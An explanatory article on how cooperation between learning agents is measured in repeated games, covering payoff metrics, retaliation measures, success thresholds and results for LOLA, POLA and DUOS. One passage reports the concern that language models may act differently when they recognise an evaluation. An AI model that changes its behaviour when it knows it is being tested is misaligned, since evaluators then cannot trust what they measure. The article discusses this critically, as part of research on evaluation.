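# Measuring cooperation in multi-agent games: how thresholds, match length, number of training runs and choice of opponents change the result

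## The games, the learning agents and the parts of an evaluation

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn at once, and each one's results depend on what the others do. Researchers who study cooperation in this field mostly use small games in which two players repeatedly choose between an action that benefits both and an action that benefits only the player who takes it. The researchers record how often the players cooperate and how many points they earn. The games date from around 1950, and researchers began ranking strategies by computer tournament around 1980. Agents that take their opponent's learning into account first appeared about a decade ago.

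Most of these games are social dilemmas: each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate.

### The games

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about prison sentences, to make an idea of Flood and Dresher's accessible to an audience of Stanford psychologists. The usual payoffs are these, with the row player's points first:

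| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) considers the choice from one player's side. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting earns more in either case, so both players defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, since it averages only 2.5 a round.

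Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, call these the most common values in the literature. However, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator. Doubling those numbers and adding 5 gives 3, 1, 5 and −1. The lone cooperator gets less than in the usual version, so no change of units can convert average scores from one version to the other.

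In each round, the players choose their actions simultaneously and receive payoffs. A match is a series of rounds between the same players, so each can respond to what the other did earlier. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. Always-defect defects in every round. In a match of 200 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 600 points each and two always-defect players earn 200 each. When tit-for-tat meets always-defect, it loses the first round 0 to 5, both defect for the other 199, and always-defect wins 204 to 199. Which strategy is better depends on whether one counts matches won or points earned, and on how many opponents reciprocate.

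In theory, repeating a game is not enough to give players a reason to cooperate. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and Axelrod follows the argument back to the first round. The argument fails when the players do not know when the game will end. Theorists express this with a discount factor γ, the weight of each round relative to the one before, which can also represent the chance that play continues after each round. At γ = 0.96, the value Foerster and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma, a match would last 25 rounds on average.

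Three other games turn up often. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Stag Hunt in which two players who both hunt the stag get 4 each, while a player who goes for a hare gets 3 and leaves a partner waiting for the stag with 0. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who is sure to stay, so the difficulty is mistrust, not temptation. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Both get 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4, so going straight is the better choice only against someone who will swerve. Strictly speaking, neither game is a full social dilemma, because defection is not the better choice against every opponent.

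In the Coin Game, the conflict plays out over many moves. A red and a blue player move around a 3 × 3 grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both players take every coin they can, each averages zero points. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, had one coin on the grid at a time, whereas Lee and colleagues had two and ended each match (called an "episode" in grid games) after 16 steps.

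### Naive learners and opponent shaping

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into an action, usually with some randomness. In the simplest version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent remembers only the last round. Its policy then consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. In tit-for-tat, the probability is 1 for the opening round and for the two outcomes in which the opponent cooperated, and 0 for the other two. In always-defect, all five probabilities are 0. The agent learns by adjusting these probabilities or, in bigger games, the weights of a neural network that produces the action probabilities.

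A naive learner adjusts its policy's parameters to improve its own payoff while treating the opponent as fixed. If V¹(θ¹, θ²) is player 1's expected discounted payoff when the two players' policies have parameters θ¹ and θ², then a naive player 1 moves θ¹ a small step in the direction that raises V¹, holding θ² constant. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners 50 times, and the pairs finished with an average of −1.98 per round, where unbroken mutual defection gives −2. This is roughly as expected, because an untrained opponent hardly reacts to what happened in the last round, so defection raises the payoff whatever the state of play and both learners drift towards it.

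Opponent shaping means choosing one's actions or updates to steer how the opponent learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which replaces the quantity above with V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² is the naive learning step that the opponent will presumably take next. That step depends on θ¹ because the opponent is adapting to player 1's policy, so player 1 can look for a policy that makes the step favourable to player 1. The opponent gains by cooperating more when player 1 reciprocates, and pairs of LOLA agents mostly finish close to tit-for-tat.

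Later methods have the same aim but work differently. POLA (Zhao et al., 2022) limits how far each update may move an agent's behaviour, whereas LOLA in effect limits the change in its parameters. M-FOS treats a whole match as one move in a larger game, where the agent's action is the policy it will play next. SHAPER uses a recurrent network, which has a memory, to shape opponents over many matches based on its own history of play.

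None of this guarantees that both sides benefit. DUOS, the method of Lee and colleagues, learns its own rule for updating a policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, it got a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds by the end of 50 matches, while DUOS itself cooperated in only 16.4%. But two copies of DUOS almost always cooperated with each other by the end.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Evaluations of this kind still follow the pattern of two tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. He recruited entrants for the first mainly among experts in game theory, as he reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), and received fourteen programs. Each played every other program, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, which cooperated at random half the time. Every match lasted exactly 200 rounds, as the entrants knew, and Axelrod ran the whole round robin five times to get steadier scores.

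Total points, not matches won, decided the ranking. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, came first with an average of 504 points a match, on a scale where constant mutual cooperation gives 600 and constant mutual defection 200. RANDOM came last with 276. The full score table in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015; this is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol) shows that tit-for-tat won the tournament without outscoring any opponent head-to-head. It defects only after its opponent defects, so it can catch up but never get ahead, and with these payoffs it never finishes more than 5 points behind. Axelrod prints one match that it lost by that margin, 236 to 241, to JOSS, a copy of tit-for-tat that occasionally defected without provocation.

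The second tournament had 62 entries, and entrants could use the results of the first (Axelrod, 1980, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). This time they did not know how long a match would be. Axelrod had announced that a match had a .00346 chance of ending with each round, which he chose to give a median length of 200 (quoted in Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*). In practice, he drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair of programs. His report lists only four of them, 63, 77, 151 and 308, and Knight and colleagues infer from the stated average of 151 that the fifth was 156.

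A .00346 chance of ending in each round implies a mean match length of about 289 rounds over many draws, but the matches Axelrod ran averaged little more than half that. Tit-for-tat won again, though Rapoport and colleagues doubt that its two victories carry over to other tournament designs.

### Rounds, matches, lifetimes and training runs

Axelrod's programs did not learn from one match to the next, so his evaluation needed only rounds, matches and a set of opponents. Evaluating learning agents adds two layers, lifetimes and training runs. A lifetime is a series of matches over which an agent keeps learning before the evaluator resets it. A training run is one complete training of a method from a new random start, and the training seed is the number that fixes the run's random draws.

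The tournaments of Lee and colleagues have all of these layers. In the matrix games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, a match was 20 rounds and a lifetime was 50 matches, with the agents updating their policies between matches. Every pairing of methods played 128 lifetimes, or 128,000 rounds. The results for DUOS and M-FOS came from five training runs each, and those for SHAPER came from three. LOLA and the naive learner had no training runs because they do all their learning during the lifetime. Nine methods played the prisoner's dilemma, and each method's score was its average reward per round against the other eight, excluding self-play (matches against a copy of itself).

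Items within one layer are not independent of each other, so it matters which layer a number comes from. In the match between tit-for-tat and JOSS, two unprovoked defections set off a chain of retaliation, and after round 25 both programs defected in every round to the end. The last 175 rounds added points, but Axelrod learned nothing new about either program from them. The same problem arises one level up, with lifetimes in a training run. If a run happens to produce an agent that always defects, another thousand lifetimes with that agent will measure its defection very precisely but provide little evidence about what the method does on the next run.

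The boundaries between layers also need checking. When Knight and colleagues got the original code of the second tournament running again, they found that Champion, the program that came second, did not reset one of its counters, so information could carry over from one match to the next. They fixed the fault for their own runs, but nobody knows whether it affected the 1980 result.

### Why the same method can end in different places

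A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma, but the repeated game has many.

Always-defect against itself is an equilibrium at any discount factor γ, since cooperating with a player who never cooperates only loses points. Tit-for-tat against itself is an equilibrium when γ is at least 2/3, because no deviation then does better than steady cooperation. Steady cooperation against tit-for-tat is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting forever is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ), which is more only when γ is below 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation is worth 5/(1 − γ²), which is more only when γ is below 2/3.

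Many more complicated arrangements are also stable among patient players. Suppose one player defects every fifth round, the other keeps cooperating, and any breach of this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. The first player averages 3.4 points a round and the second 2.4. The second still has no reason to break the pattern, because doing so would soon bring its average down towards 1. Defecting every sixth or seventh round instead gives further equilibria. The general result is the folk theorem, which Foerster and colleagues cite when they state that the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria.

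A learning agent starts from random parameters and adjusts them step by step using its update rule, without comparing the possible equilibria to find the best one. Two runs of the same code can therefore settle in different equilibria. This seems to have happened with LOLA. When LOLA agents had to estimate their updates from sampled play, Foerster and colleagues report an average of −1.17 per round over 50 training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Few of those runs may have ended near −1.17. If 83% had ended in full cooperation at −1 and 17% in full defection at −2, the mean would be the same and the standard deviation would be 0.38, close to the reported figure.

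Zhao and colleagues saw the split more directly. When they gave LOLA agents neural-network policies that took in the whole history of play, the agents sometimes learned to reciprocate and often learned to always defect. The way a policy is written down can also matter. LOLA found tit-for-tat with simple five-number policies, but when they re-expressed those policies in different coordinates, which left the set of possible behaviours unchanged, it failed to find tit-for-tat on any run, by their own success criterion.

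The claim that a method cooperates is about a distribution of outcomes, and the evaluator decides how to sample and summarise that distribution. The evaluator has to define which behaviour counts as cooperation and how much of it makes a run a success. They also have to choose the length of a match, what the players know about that length, the number of training runs, the opponents, and which published methods to include and in what form. Axelrod had to make several of these decisions even though the programs he tested did not learn.

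## Deciding what to count as cooperation

After a match, an evaluator can report how much each player earned, how much the pair earned together, how often each player cooperated, or how each responded to the other's defections. Agents with similar results on one of these measures can have very different results on another.

### Payoffs and cooperation rates

In a match of T rounds, let u₁(t) be player 1's payoff in round t. The simplest measures are:

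- own payoff: U₁ = (1/T) Σ u₁(t)
- joint payoff: W = (U₁ + U₂)/2
- cooperation rate: c₁ = (number of rounds in which player 1 cooperates)/T

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), a paper on experiments with language models, presents a player's own payoff and cooperation rate in this form.

Most learning agents try to raise their own payoff, but a player's payoff does not show how the player earned it. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, a player can average 3 points per round by cooperating with a cooperator in every round. It can also average 3 by exploiting its opponent in half the rounds, for 5 points each, and mutually defecting in the rest, for 1 point each. The opponent averages 3 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

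Joint payoff is hard to interpret because exploitation reduces it only slightly. The two players together get 6 points from a round of mutual cooperation, 5 when one exploits the other, and 2 from mutual defection. If one player always cooperates and the other always defects, they average 2.5 points each per round, or 83% of full cooperation. Two players who choose at random average 2.25, or 75%. It helps to measure from mutual defection instead, as (W − 1)/(3 − 1), where W is the average payoff per player per round. This puts random play at 62.5% and one-sided exploitation at 75%. But the score still depends on the payoff table. With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, one-sided exploitation averages −1.5 per player, halfway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

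The cooperation rate does not depend on the payoffs, but it does not show when players cooperate. Suppose each player cooperates in half the rounds. Each averages 2 points if they cooperate in the same rounds, but 2.5 if each cooperates only when the other defects. The point in the match at which a player defects also matters. In *M3-BENCH*, a set of 24 games for language models, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may cooperate for several rounds only to exploit the other's trust at a critical moment. In a 20-round match, an agent that defects only in the last round has a cooperation rate of 95%.

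Grid games have no single "cooperate" action, so the evaluator has to define a measure of cooperation. For the Coin Game, Zhao and colleagues divided the number of coins an agent took in its own colour by the total number it took. An agent that picks up only one coin all match, in its own colour, gets a perfect ratio, so the ratio should be reported with the score, as they did. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) called a pair of policies cooperative if it maximises the sum of the two players' payoffs. They consider this natural for symmetric games but note that people also care how the total is divided.

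### DUOS against a naive learner

In one result that Lee and colleagues report, the joint payoff alone could suggest a fairly cooperative pair, although the points were split very unequally. Over lifetimes of 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS averaged 3.96 points a round against a naive learner, which averaged 0.90. The joint payoff was 2.43, or 81% of full cooperation. The learner would have done better to defect in every round, which guarantees at least 1 point a round whatever the opponent does.

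In the last match, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. How often they cooperated in the same round can be calculated from their payoffs. With the usual payoffs, a player's average is 1 + 4c₂ − c₁ − m, where c₁ is its own cooperation rate, c₂ is the opponent's and m is the share of rounds in which both cooperate. DUOS averaged 4.39, so m was about 16%, which means the learner cooperated nearly every time DUOS did. In just over three quarters of rounds, DUOS scored 5 points by defecting while the learner cooperated, and in the remaining 7% or so both defected.

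Lee and colleagues also ran a control in which DUOS played its final policy, unchanged, from the first match onwards. The learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds by the end. Over the lifetime, DUOS averaged 1.42 and the learner 1.15, for a joint payoff of 1.28. Compared with this control, DUOS's changing policy nearly doubled the joint payoff but left the learner worse off. The change therefore appears as a large improvement when methods are ranked by joint payoff and as a loss when they are ranked by the lower of the two payoffs, a problem that reporting both payoffs avoids.

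When DUOS played a copy of itself, by contrast, both copies cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over the lifetime and in 99.8% by the end, and they averaged about 2.93 points each. Joint payoff, own payoff and cooperation rate all indicate cooperation here. However, when Lee and colleagues trained DUOS against copies of itself, they credited each copy with the average of the two payoffs, whereas against a naive learner they rewarded DUOS only for its own points. The self-play result is therefore good evidence that DUOS can sustain cooperation, but weaker evidence that a purely selfish objective would have led it to cooperate.

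### Match wins and mean payoff

Some evaluators also count how many opponents a method beats. In the prisoner's dilemma this amounts to a measure of who cooperated less. The only rounds that separate the players are those in which one defects alone and gets 5 while the other gets 0, so

U₁ − U₂ = 5(c₂ − c₁).

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses a "good-partner rating", the fraction of matches in which a player cooperated at least as much as its partner. With these payoffs, whoever cooperated in fewer rounds wins the match, so the rating equals the fraction of matches the player did not win.

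A player's mean payoff does not depend on the gap between its score and its opponent's. As Lee and colleagues note, winning by 2.10 to 1.30 earns less than drawing at 3 each. DUOS had the highest mean payoff in the prisoner's dilemma tournament although it lost six of its eight pairings. It never lost by more than 0.27 points a round, and in some losses it still scored more than it would have under mutual defection. For example, it lost to a version of LOLA by 2.58 to 2.76, and both players did better than if they had both defected.

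The mismatch was reversed in Stag Hunt, where DUOS won all six of its pairings but came fifth of seven on mean payoff. The only way to outscore an opponent is to take a hare while the opponent waits for the stag, and that earns a point less than hunting the stag together. M-FOS, which finished first, lost to DUOS by 3.57 to 3.71 but drew with SHAPER at 3.97 each.

A result from Chicken shows that a third quantity, rank, can differ from the other two. Lee and colleagues compared two versions of DUOS in a field of six, one trained on the prisoner's dilemma and one trained on Chicken. M-FOS mostly drives straight in this game. The DUOS version trained on the prisoner's dilemma rarely swerved, so the two kept crashing, and DUOS earned 0.11 a round and lost by only 0.20. The version trained on Chicken swerved, earned 0.98 and lost by 2.89. It also had the higher mean payoff across the field, 2.11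 compared with 1.81, but it ranked third while the other version ranked first, because its swerving raised M-FOS's mean from 1.60 to 2.31.

Counting wins makes sense in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In a social dilemma, it penalises cooperation, which is usually what the evaluator is looking for. Mean payoff is better for judging how well an agent serves its own interests, but it can reward exploitation as readily as cooperation, as the naive learner's 0.90 shows.

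### Retaliation and forgiveness

None of these averages shows how a player reacts to what the other does. For that, researchers use conditional probabilities. If aₜ is the player's action in round t and bₜ the opponent's, the retaliation rate is

P(aₜ = defect | bₜ₋₁ = defect).

Forgiveness has at least two definitions. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) it is the probability of cooperating after the opponent has defected. That is simply 1 minus the retaliation rate, so reporting both adds nothing. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, instead count how often a player cooperates once the opponent has defected and then gone back to cooperating:

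P(aₜ = cooperate | bₜ₋₂ = defect, bₜ₋₁ = cooperate).

Tit-for-tat scores 0 on the first definition and 1 on the second. A reader who sees only "forgiveness rate" cannot tell which definition applies.

Conditional measures reveal disadvantages of cooperating that an overall cooperation rate does not show. Ong and colleagues adjusted the internal activations of Mistral-Nemo, a fairly small language model, to make it act as if various personality traits were stronger or weaker. Making it more agreeable cut its median retaliation rate from 1.00 to 0.25 and raised its cooperation rate against an opponent that always defects from 0 to 0.44. Pairs of agreeable players got 60% fewer total years in prison than unadjusted pairs, but agreeable players consistently had the worst individual results.

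A fuller description gives the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Zhao and colleagues report these probabilities for the prisoner's dilemma, averaged over 20 training runs. POLA agents with neural networks cooperated with probability 0.99 after mutual cooperation, 0.85 after exploiting the other player, 0.45 after being exploited and 0.02 after mutual defection. These agents are much more lenient than tit-for-tat towards a first defection. Even so, a policy with exactly these probabilities would eventually cooperate with a constant defector in only about 4% of rounds, because once it has defected in return it almost never cooperates again.

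*SODE* (2026) compares an agent's cooperation rate with two sorts of partner, generous ones and extortionate ones, which try to keep most of the gains from cooperation for themselves. The measure is the difference:

c(generous partner) − c(extortionate partner).

An agent that always cooperates and one that always defects both score 0, so readers also need a payoff or a plain cooperation rate to tell them apart.

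A conditional measure can only be computed if its condition occurs. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, and so do two players who cooperate unconditionally. Neither match contains a defection to punish or forgive, so self-play can't be used to distinguish reciprocity from unconditional cooperation when the agents always cooperate with each other.

### Adding a defector

The remedy is to test agents against an opponent that defects. Zhao and colleagues tested trained agents against a hard-coded opponent that always does. In their game, mutual cooperation is worth 1/3, mutual defection 0 and cooperating alone −1/3. An unconditional cooperator would average −1/3 against this opponent, and the best possible result is 0. POLA agents averaged close to 0 against it over ten training runs, and scored close to 1/3 with each other. The researchers repeated the test in the Coin Game with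 an opponent that takes the shortest path to every coin, whatever its colour, and POLA agents again scored close to 0.

They wanted this distinction because unconditional cooperation gives a self-interested partner no reason to cooperate. They also did not compare POLA with methods that change what an agent is trying to maximise, because those could learn to cooperate unconditionally.

The test means little without the self-play score, because an agent that always defects passes it perfectly, and many LOLA agents in the same experiment had learned to always defect. The test also does not detect milder exploitation. A player who tolerates a defection every fifth round but punishes more frequent defection would still pass.

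Lerer and Peysakhovich combine the two tests and add one more. If S₁(X, Y) is the payoff to strategy X when it plays Y, and S₂(X, Y) is the payoff to Y, their measures are:

- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X), how well X does with a copy of itself
- Safety(X) = S₁(X, always-defect) − S₁(always-defect, always-defect), how much X loses to a defector
- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, always-cooperate) − S₂(X, always-defect), how much a partner gains by cooperating with X instead of defecting

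The table gives these in points per round for a 200-round prisoner's dilemma, alongside the totals that Lerer and Peysakhovich measured in a 5 × 5 version of the Coin Game.

| Strategy | Prisoner's dilemma: SelfMatch / Safety / IncentC | Coin Game: SelfMatch / Safety / IncentC |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 / −1 / −2 | 68 / −58 / −41 |
| Always defect | 1 / 0 / −1 | 2 / 0 / −58 |
| Tit-for-tat (in the Coin Game, amTFT) | 3 / −0.005 / 1.98 | 63 / −16 / 33 |
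| Grim trigger | 3 / −0.005 / 1.98 | 2 / 0 / −59 |

Grim trigger cooperates until the other player first defects and then defects forever. In the prisoner's dilemma it is indistinguishable from tit-for-tat on all three measures, but in the Coin Game it is almost indistinguishable from always-defect. This is because it treats any move its own cooperative policy would not have made as a defection, and a grid offers many harmless ways to reach a coin. The amTFT agent instead estimates how much the partner gained from each unexpected move, and punishes only when those gains are large enough in total. A strategy's scores in the matrix game may therefore not carry over to a setting where the agent has to work out for itself what counts as defection.

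Fixed opponents can only reveal the weaknesses they happen to exploit. A harder test is to train an opponent against the agent. When Lerer and Peysakhovich did this in the Coin Game, selfish learners learned to exploit an unconditional cooperator but to cooperate with amTFT. Lee and colleagues turn the idea into a number, exploitability, which for the prisoner's dilemma is

S₂(X, trained exploiter) − S₂(X, tit-for-tat).

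DUOS scored 0.078, so an opponent trained to beat it gained little more than tit-for-tat would have. The score is a lower bound because training may not find the best exploiter. Ong and colleagues use a similar term, "exploitability rate", for how often an agent cooperates with an opponent that always defects, so the two figures are not comparable.

### What small games can show

Researchers disagree about how well any of these measures predicts behaviour outside the games. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (November 2025), Cecilia Elena Tilli argues against more such experiments, mainly those with language models. She argues that the classic games are too simple to generalise from, while in more complex scenarios it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Language models are also sensitive to wording that is irrelevant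 to the game, have probably met the prisoner's dilemma in their training data, and may behave differently when they recognise a test. And if a model cooperates, it may do so only because it is bad at pursuing goals, in which case the result would give false reassurance about later models.

Some later evidence supports her. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that language models' cooperation in repeated games hardly changes with the probability of further rounds, although cooperation should be less attractive when further rounds are less likely. The models also cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the last round than with players who had no history yet, which is hard to reconcile with reciprocity.

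Tilli proposes first studying the properties that produce cooperation, such as whether an agent keeps commitments that put it at a disadvantage or how easily others can exploit it, and then studying how each property affects the outcome when agents interact. She still considers simulated dilemmas useful for testing whether agents with known properties behave as predicted.

Most of her objections are much weaker against agents like LOLA and DUOS. These agents start from random parameters, so they have no prior exposure to the prisoner's dilemma and cannot recognise an evaluation, and their training explicitly maximises a payoff. Her objection about simplicity does apply, but simplicity also has advantages. With five-number policies, researchers can calculate expected payoffs exactly, without sampling error. They can also trace where each point came from, as in the match between DUOS and the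 naive learner. The joint payoff in that match was respectable, so the exploitation would have been harder to spot in a larger game.

Failures in small games are also more informative than successes. If an agent cannot learn to reciprocate with two actions and a memory of one round, there is little reason to expect it to do so in a richer setting. An agent that succeeds, however, may have relied on the game's simplicity. For language models, the evaluator can at least check whether the result stays the same when the game is reworded. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* does this by presenting the same game with neutral labels, with moral labels ("cooperate fairly" and "exploit") and in terms of risk.

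The most direct reply would be evidence that behaviour in the games predicts behaviour elsewhere. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that language models' play in economic games predicts how well teams of them do scientific work. But members of a scientific team mostly share a goal, so the finding is weaker evidence about settings where one agent can gain at another's expense.

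## Setting a success threshold

Once the evaluator has a measure, the usual next step is to turn it into a success rate, the share of training runs with a score above some threshold. If N runs end with scores x₁ to x_N and the threshold is τ, then

F(τ) = (number of runs with xₙ > τ)/N.

A statement such as "18 of 20 runs learned to cooperate" is easy to understand and gives readers one number per method to compare. But the number depends on the threshold τ, so two evaluators who choose different values of τ can rank the same methods differently from the same runs.

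### Runs that end in one of two places

When every run ends in either cooperation or defection, a success rate is appealing because the mean describes none of the runs. This may have been true of LOLA's average of −1.17. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) therefore reports the share of its simulations that reach cooperation. Its populations of learners end either in always-defect or in generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some of the opponent's defections. In populations of 1,000, the game's payoffs and the spread of learning rates almost fully determine the outcome. In populations of 10, the outcome varies between repeats, so the fraction that reaches cooperation is a useful summary. The exact threshold hardly matters when no run ends between the two outcomes.

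But apparent splits are not always real. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which presents a set of test games mixing cooperation and competition, describes one setting where 30 training runs appeared to form a low group and a high group. A dip test, which measures how far the data are from the nearest distribution with a single peak, gave a p-value of 0.88, so the researchers withdrew the claim of two groups and described the results as one widely spread group. A test on 30 runs can miss a real split, but a threshold through the middle would probably have divided runs that differed mainly by chance.

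Even when a split is real, the success rate discards how far each run was from the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Method A scores 0.79 in every run, while method B scores 0.81 in half its runs and 0 in the other half. A's success rate is 0% and B's is 50%, yet A's mean score is nearly twice B's.

The "optimality gap" from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) keeps a target but avoids this problem. It is the average amount by which runs fall short of the target, counting any run above the target as zero. With a target of 0.8, A's gap is 0.01 and B's is 0.40.

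### POLA's test for tit-for-tat

Zhao and colleagues compared the success rates of POLA and LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma with a memory of one round. They counted how many of 20 training runs "found TFT" (tit-for-tat). A run counted if the two agents earned more than 80% of the socially optimal reward when playing each other and each cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the opponent defected. The first condition rules out pairs that mostly defect, and the second rules out unconditional cooperators.

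"Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness" repeats the count of runs that found tit-for-tat for several values of a cooperation factor f. Each player who cooperates loses 1 point and adds f/2 points to both players' scores, so the game is a social dilemma when f is between 1 and 2. LOLA with five-number policies found tit-for-tat in every run at every f above 1. LOLA with neural networks failed at the lower values of f, whereas POLA succeeded with both kinds of policy.

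Zhao and colleagues call their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and report the agents' average cooperation probabilities, without thresholds, in an appendix. At f = 1.33, neural-network LOLA agents cooperated with probability 0.41 after mutual cooperation, while POLA agents did so with probability 0.99. This supports the ranking, although the 0.41 is a mean and could again come from a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

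The appendix also shows that methods with the same success rate can fail in different ways. Naive learners never found tit-for-tat, and neither did LOLA when the researchers re-expressed its five-number policies in other coordinates, so both have a success rate of 0%. But the naive learners mostly defected whatever had happened in the last round, while the LOLA agents cooperated with probability 0.96 after the opponent had exploited them and almost never otherwise.

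The limit of 0.65 is lenient, since tit-for-tat never cooperates after its opponent defects. At f = 1.1, neural-network POLA agents cooperated with an average probability of 0.49 after being exploited, which means at least 7 of the 20 runs would fail a limit of 0.25. LOLA with five-number policies averaged 0.00, so few or none of its runs would fail. A stricter limit would therefore lower POLA's success rate relative to that version of LOLA. LOLA with neural networks would still do poorly, because at this value of f it hardly cooperated even after mutual cooperation.

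The thresholds also affected tuning. Zhao and colleagues tried various learning rates and other settings, and for each method reported the ones that produced tit-for-tat most often. With other thresholds, they might have chosen other settings. Fully checking the effect of the thresholds would therefore require repeating the tuning, not just recounting the published runs.

### Percentages of the optimum

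The same behaviour can meet a threshold of "more than 80% of the optimum" in one game and miss it in another, because the percentage depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. If two players take turns exploiting each other under the usual payoffs, each averages 2.5 a round, or 83% of the optimum, and they pass. In POLA's game with f = 1.33, a lone defector gets 2/3, a lone cooperator gets −1/3 and mutual cooperation gives 1/3 each. Players who take turns exploiting each other there average 1/6, or 50% of the optimum, and fail.

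A percentage of the optimum is meaningless when payoffs are negative. Zhao and colleagues show that multiplying their payoffs by 3 and subtracting 2 gives the payoffs in the original LOLA paper, where mutual cooperation is worth −1 and mutual defection −2. The rescaling doesn't change which policies are better, but mutual defection now scores 200% of the optimum, and every possible pair of agents scores above 80%.

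The remedy is again to measure from mutual defection. For any payoff table, the score is

s = (x − P)/(R − P),

where x is the pair's average payoff per player, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and P is the payoff for mutual defection. Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves s unchanged. The table gives the plain percentage of the optimum first and s second.

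| Behaviour of the pair | Usual payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0) | POLA's game, f = 1.33 | Original LOLA payoffs (0, −1, −2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| They take turns exploiting each other | 83% / 75% | 50% / 50% | 150% / 50% |
| Both choose at random | 75% / 62.5% | 50% / 50% | 150% / 50% |
| Both always defect | 33% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 200% / 0% |

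In POLA's game P is 0, so the two percentages are identical and the rule works as it is. The rule can mislead when applied to a payoff table where P is not 0. For example, in Lee and colleagues' tournament, the joint payoff of DUOS and the naive learner was 81% of the optimum, just enough to pass, but s was only 71.5%.

Plots need the same care. To show several games on one chart, Lee and colleagues divide each reward by the game's payoff for mutual cooperation, which puts mutual defection at 33% in the prisoner's dilemma and 0% in Chicken. This difference doesn't matter when the curves climb to 100%, as theirs do, but a threshold of, say, 50% would be much easier to reach in the prisoner's dilemma than in Chicken.

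Rescaling does not make different games equivalent. Two players who take turns exploiting each other still score 75% with the usual payoffs and 50% with POLA's, because a round with a lone defector lowers the pair's combined payoff by relatively less in the usual game. If both players cooperate at random with the same probability, they must cooperate in 80% of rounds to reach s = 80% in POLA's game, but in only about 69% with the usual payoffs. The cooperation rate is therefore worth reporting too.

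In a grid game, the evaluator must first measure R and P by running reference policies. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of the Coin Game, two unconditional cooperators earned 68 each and two defectors earned 2 each. Their amTFT agents earned 63 each, which would give s = 92%.

### A ranking that reverses

The choice of threshold can also reverse a ranking within a single game. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) studies which equilibrium learning agents reach when a game has several. The baseline, ippo, trains each agent with a standard algorithm that ignores the other agents' learning. Another method, peer_only, is a form of opponent shaping that adds a correction for how an agent's behaviour affects what its partner learns.

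One of their tests uses the cooking game Overcooked, in a layout called forced coordination. A counter separates two cooks, and neither can make soup alone. Each delivered soup earns 20 points, which they split equally, so the difficulty is coordination and neither cook is tempted to defect. The researchers trained each method 25 times, starting every method from the same 25 sets of initial network weights.

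| Final score over 25 runs | ippo | peer_only |
|---|---|---|
| Runs above 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Runs above 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 3.10 | 4.77 |
| Mean without the best run | 1.79 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Best run | 34.5 | 117 |

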